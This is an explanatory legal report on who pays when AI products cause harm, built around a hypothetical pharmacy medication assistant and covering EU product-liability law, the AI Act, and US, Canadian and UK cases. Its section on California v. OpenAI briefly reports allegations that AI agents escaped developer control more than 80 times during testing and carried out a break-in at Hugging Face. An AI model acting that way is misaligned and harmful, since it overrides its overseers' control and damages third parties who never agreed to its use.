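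The pharmacy chain knows its customers and decides how to use the product. If it advertises the assistant as a replacement for a pharmacist, or removes a warning from the app, it creates risks the other companies cannot control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Under that approach, the chain would be responsible for a misleading advertisement even if the model gave the bad answer.

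Liability can also drive useful products off the market. Schäfer and Schönenberger report that many manufacturers facing large damages and high insurance premiums left the market. The risk is greatest for people who publish models for free, because they earn nothing from the models, cannot see who uses them and cannot correct copies that others have downloaded. It would make little sense to hold a volunteer liable for advertising by companies in the supply chain, but the volunteer can still describe the model's known faults. A large company that releases a model to attract business has more money to test it before release.

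### Indemnities, insurance and firms that cannot pay

One company can promise to cover another's losses, an arrangement called an indemnity. The provider might promise to repay the pharmacy chain if a customer wins a claim over a dangerous answer. This works well if the provider can fix the assistant and has the money to pay. According to the National Law Review, sellers may refuse to cover inaccurate output, and buyers can then ask for better error detection or human review instead.

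Insurance spreads a loss over many companies and can also reward prevention. Suppose a policy covers all the harm from the assistant, and the insurer charges 25 percent more than it expects to pay out. The premium would be $1.3 million a year without the filter and $260,000 with it, a saving much larger than the cost of the filter. But the insurer has to know that the filter works before it can offer the lower premium. If it charges everyone the same price, the provider gains nothing from being safer.

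Insurers also struggle when many customers could make claims at once. One faulty model update could affect all 50 medication assistants built on that model in the same week. Honigman, a law firm, reports that insurers increasingly limited or excluded AI losses in 2025 and 2026. The risk of simultaneous claims may be one reason. Honigman also asks what a seller's indemnity is worth without insurance behind it.

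A small provider may be able to pay very little for the harm a failure causes. If the firm has $200,000 and no insurance, it cannot lose more than that, whatever it promised in its contract. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend $300,000 on a filter, even if it could borrow the money. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that companies generally take too little care when they cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

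For this reason, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers both who could have prevented a harm and who has the resources to repair it. These may be different parties. Making the pharmacy chain answer for a provider that cannot pay would give the chain a reason to choose a safer provider and insist on insurance. It might also lead large chains to avoid small providers, including good ones.

If the provider goes bankrupt, someone else has to bear its share of the loss. Suppose a customer suffers $100,000 of harm, and a court assigns 60 percent of the fault to the provider, 30 percent to the chain and 10 percent to the customer. Under one rule, each party pays only its own share, so the chain pays $30,000 and the customer bears $70,000. A second rule divides the provider's share between the other two in proportion to their fault, so the chain pays $75,000 and the customer bears $25,000. Nguyen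 and colleagues found this rule much more common in American law than splitting the missing share equally. A third rule makes the chain pay everything except the customer's own share, or $90,000, and leaves it to recover what it can from the bankrupt provider.

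## How the law divides liability for AI failures

If one company in the supply chain is bankrupt, where an injured customer lives largely determines whether she gets paid. A new European Union law on defective products covers software. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom rely on a mixture of court cases and narrower statutes.

Suppose a customer in Germany tells the medication assistant that she has kidney disease and asks what to take for back pain. It recommends a painkiller that people with her condition should avoid. Her kidneys fail, which costs her €100,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

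### Whether software advice is a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It imposes strict liability, so a company must pay for harm from its defective products even if nobody can show that the company was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An AI assistant that went on sale earlier stays under the old law, though a substantial update could bring it under the new one.

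The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product. Its preamble adds that this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. But it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so the provider might argue that its assistant only gave the customer information.

This argument has some precedent. In 2021 the EU's top court considered a newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product.

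The customer seems to have the better argument. The assistant composed advice in response to her question, and under the preamble, manufacturers are responsible for products they design with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. Her case would be weaker if the assistant had only shown her an outdated leaflet. No court has yet ruled on this under the new law, and Messner-Kreuzbauer (2026), in *The Revised Product Liability Directive*, lists the treatment of AI and information among the directive's open questions.

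### Which losses count

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data not used for work. The customer can claim her medical costs and lost wages because they result from a physical injury. National law determines whether she can also claim for pain and suffering.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss. If the assistant had talked her into buying a useless but harmless medicine, she could not recover the price. Nor could someone recover money that their AI agent sent to the wrong account, a gap ActuIA considers important for businesses that sell agents. Discrimination and privacy breaches do not qualify by themselves either, so a job applicant rejected by a biased tool would have to claim under another law. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the pharmacy chain could not recover its own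 losses.

### Which companies she can sue

| Company | Its role under the directive | When it is liable to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Manufacturer | If the assistant was defective |
| Model developer | Manufacturer of a component | If the model was defective and made the assistant defective |
| Pharmacy chain offering the assistant under the provider's name | Distributor | If she can't identify a liable company in the EU, and the chain doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request |
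| Pharmacy chain offering the assistant under its own name | Manufacturer | If the assistant was defective |
| Pharmacy chain that first brings a foreign provider's assistant into the EU | Importer | If the assistant was defective |

A pharmacy chain that sells the assistant under its own name therefore becomes liable as a manufacturer, even if it did no work on the software. This seems fair, since customers may trust the assistant because of the pharmacy's name.

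The model developer has a defence if the fault came from the provider's design or instructions. For example, the provider might have limited answers to two sentences, which cut out the model's warning about kidney disease. The provider has no matching defence if the fault came from the model, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it chose to build in.

Volunteers who publish free, open-source models outside any business are exempt. If the provider builds its assistant on such a model, the provider alone is liable for the model's faults. A company that supplies free software in exchange for personal data is generally not exempt.

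### What makes an assistant defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test does not cover usefulness, so an assistant that responds to every hard question by telling the user to ask a pharmacist in the morning may be useless at night, but it would not be defective for that reason alone.

A warning can't make an unsafe product safe, so the provider could not escape liability just by displaying "AI can make mistakes" under each answer. Courts must also consider how people can be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse. Even if the customer had not mentioned her kidney disease, she could argue that many people forget to do so and that a safe assistant would have asked.

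Courts will still have to decide whether to look for a defect in the individual answer or in the assistant as a whole. An answer that recommends this painkiller to someone who has just mentioned kidney disease looks plainly defective. But if the assistant gives only one dangerous answer in 20,000, the provider could argue that it is safer than many pharmacists and that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The provider could make this argument even under strict liability, which applies only when there is a defect.

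A 2015 ruling by the EU's top court, described in Mondaq's *Defective by design*, helps customers of unusually unreliable products. The case concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. If a group of devices failed much more often than normal, a court could treat every device in the group as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. The ruling is harder to apply to a very reliable AI assistant that makes a rare but terrible mistake.

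### How she can prove it

The customer normally has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. She has her own conversation, but the provider has the test results, the complaints and the record of changes to the filter. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the provider to present the evidence in a form she can understand, so raw server records may not be enough.

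This covers only evidence the defendant has. The directive sets no rules for getting evidence from companies outside the lawsuit, so the customer may want to sue the model developer as well as the provider.

The court must presume that the assistant was defective if the provider withholds evidence it had to disclose. The court must do the same if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent her kind of injury. Medical device law already contains such rules. The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices don't apply yet, so she can't rely on a breach of those.

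Another presumption applies when the technology makes proof excessively difficult for the customer despite the disclosure. She then only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The provider can still try to prove the opposite.

Suppose 3 in 100 people with her condition suffer kidney failure within a month of taking the painkiller, compared with 1 in 100 of those who don't take it. About two of every three failures among people who took it would not otherwise have happened, so the chance that the painkiller caused her injury is (3 − 1)/3, or about 67 percent. That might not be enough in a country whose courts normally require near certainty, but it could be enough to show that the link is likely. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a number, so national courts may disagree about how high the chance must be.

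### Updates and undiscoverable faults

Suppose the assistant was safe when it went on sale, and the model developer introduced the fault in an update three months later. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after sale. The new directive removes this defence for software still under the manufacturer's control, including updates the manufacturer supplies or allows another company to supply. A provider that builds on a rented model has probably allowed the developer's updates. The provider also can't use the defence if its failure to supply a necessary safety update made the product unsafe.

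The provider has another possible defence if the state of science made the defect impossible to discover. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not by what the provider knew. A large enough test would probably reveal a failure that occurs once in 20,000 questions, and the expense of such a test would not make the failure impossible to discover. The defence would be stronger if the failure depended on a property of language models that no researcher had yet observed.

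### Who pays when several companies are liable

If the provider and the developer are both liable, the customer can claim the full €100,000 from either. The company that pays can then try to recover part of it from the other. If the provider is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss instead of the customer.

This protection fails if the provider is the only liable company. Suppose the fault was in the provider's filter, the model worked properly, and the pharmacy chain was only a distributor that promptly identified the provider. The customer might then get nothing. Countries can set up compensation schemes for such cases, but the directive doesn't require them to.

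No contract can reduce what the companies owe the customer, but a clause that caps the developer's liability at the provider's annual fees may still affect how those two companies divide the loss. The directive also lets small software firms ask for protection. If the pharmacy chain builds the assistant into its own product, it can agree not to seek repayment from the small firm that supplied the faulty software, though the customer could still sue both.

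A court can reduce her compensation if she was partly to blame, for instance for falsely telling the assistant that her kidneys were healthy. It can't reduce her compensation on the grounds that an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. She generally has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learned, about the injury, the defect and which company is liable.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

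EU countries must write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and the law firm could find no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria finished consulting the public on a draft in November, but its parliament had listed no government bill as of 4 December. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive, although it is outside the EU (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

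A delay matters because people generally can't use a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. Courts must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and an injured person may be able to seek compensation from the state for its delay. Both routes are much less certain than the one open to the customer in Germany.

The rules will also differ somewhat between countries that meet the deadline. Finland will not allow companies the defence that a fault was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith also reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for customers to use the presumptions for difficult cases. The directive doesn't clearly allow that difference, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

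### When another company becomes the provider

The Product Liability Directive determines who pays after an injury, while Article 25 of the AI Act determines who must meet the safety duties beforehand when a product passes from one company to another. Another company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of three things.

| What the company does | An invented example |
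|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | The pharmacy chain renames the treatment assistant after itself |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | The chain replaces the language model in the treatment assistant |
| Changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk | The chain takes a tool that finds leaflets and sets it up to recommend treatments |

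In each case the chain would have to ensure that the assistant had the required technical file, risk management and conformity assessment. The original provider would have to cooperate and share the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

If the chain only changes the name, a contract can leave the duties with the original provider. But even with that contract, an injured customer could treat the chain as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. A chain that relies on such a contract should therefore check that the provider is carrying out those duties.

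### The dispute over a second liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases where a company had been careless. The proposal would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that carelessness proved by a customer had affected the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal could have helped people sue over financial losses or discrimination where national law allowed such claims.

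The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, after that summer's incidents with AI agents, the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in a European Parliament debate about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that AI companies should have to pay for damage just as the maker of an exploding phone charger does, and wants a liability law to cover the testing and development of AI as well. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that Europe already has a full set of rules in the AI Act and needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has likewise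 said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

The Product Liability Directive already treats AI software much like a charger when it injures someone, which weakens the charger comparison. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act lets officials investigate and fine companies, but a fine doesn't compensate the victim. Neither law clearly covers the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim was a company and the agents were still in testing.

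A new law would be most useful if it concentrated on such gaps, because repeating the rules on defective products would add paperwork without helping anyone new. Jahangir reports that Axel Voss, himself from the centre-right, is among the members of parliament who see gaps in the current rules, so the disagreement does not exactly follow party lines.

### Five cases from common-law countries

In common-law countries, judges develop much of the law of compensation case by case. No case covers the whole AI supply chain, but several each deal with one part of it.

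| Case | Whose responsibility it tests | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The deployer | The airline lost in February 2024 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | The provider | A judge let age claims proceed as a group in May 2025 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The developer, which also sold the product | The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | The manufacturer and the user | A jury divided the fault in August 2025; the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 |
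| *California v. OpenAI* | The developer, during testing | California sued on 16 November 2026 |

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, to buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. When Moffatt brought a claim in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

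Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The small-claims tribunal's ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply well to a pharmacy chain that blames its AI assistant. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, a kind of loss the EU's directive would have excluded.

In *Mobley*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplied the hiring software, rather than the employers that used it. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

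When the court later let older applicants join the age claim, it did not find that Workday had discriminated. The agent theory comes from employment law, so it may not help a pharmacy customer. Still, it gives providers a reason to be careful about advertising software that makes decisions for its users. A provider whose tool only stores applications would be much harder to sue under this theory.

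*Garcia* concerned a 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother sued Google and Character Technologies, the app's developer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

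This resembles the EU's distinction between software and information. An American customer of the hypothetical assistant would do better to argue that it was not designed to check for kidney disease than that one of its sentences was false. However, the case settled before a jury decided whether the app was defective, and a ruling at this early stage is not strong precedent.

### When the user shares the blame

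In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was entirely responsible. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

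The case suggests that a company that encourages people to trust its product too much may have to pay for the resulting harm, even if the user was careless. In the example of the invented assistant, this could apply to a chain that advertises "a pharmacist in your pocket" while telling customers in small print to check every answer. But the jury put most of the blame on the driver, and Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the victims lose whatever the driver can't pay.

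### California's case against OpenAI

*California v. OpenAI* concerns harm that occurs before a product reaches any customer. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in at Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

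California calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that endanger or interfere with the public. This lets the state ask a judge to order changes without first finding an injured customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

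OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Knowing that other companies have the same problem may help a court judge which precautions are realistic. But a whole industry can be careless, so a shared problem would not by itself make OpenAI's precautions adequate.

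If the state wins, other developers will have a strong reason to secure their tests. But public nuisance is a broad idea, and a judge may be reluctant to use it to supervise how a company builds software. A statute could set out developers' duties more clearly.

### Laws that stop companies from blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the invented example, this would apply to the model developer, the provider and the pharmacy chain.

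AB 316 does not make any of the companies automatically liable. The customer still has to prove her case, and each company can argue that it didn't cause the injury, couldn't have foreseen it or was less at fault than someone else. The law therefore helps her most when the companies agree that the AI gave dangerous advice but deny that anyone is responsible for it.

The SAFE AI Act, a proposed federal law, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That would fit a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim had no contract with the developer. It is less clear that the Act would help the pharmacy's customer, who chose to use the assistant and received the kind of output it was built to produce. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer,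 so it may change a great deal or never become law.

### Britain's shift from driver to company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest example of a statute that moves responsibility from a user to a company. It lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, called an authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and has enough money to meet its obligations.

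While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, regulators deal with the company. The person must still insure the vehicle, make sure children wear seat belts and take over when it properly asks them to. The Act also restricts advertising vehicles as self-driving when they are not authorised, which addresses the kind of confusion the plaintiffs alleged in *Benavides*.

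The immunity applies only to criminal offences. Compensation is covered by an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out which company wrote the faulty software before getting paid.

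Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. The government chose to start with permits for small trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, and plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until the immunity takes effect and the government authorises a car, people who use driver-assistance systems on British roads remain responsible for the driving.

The Act could be a useful model for other AI products, but only if a regulator first decides that people can safely stop checking the system. Parliament set the standard as at least that of a careful and competent human driver. An equivalent law for the medication assistant would need a standard based on careful and competent pharmacists, and a company with enough money to pay when the assistant fell short of it.
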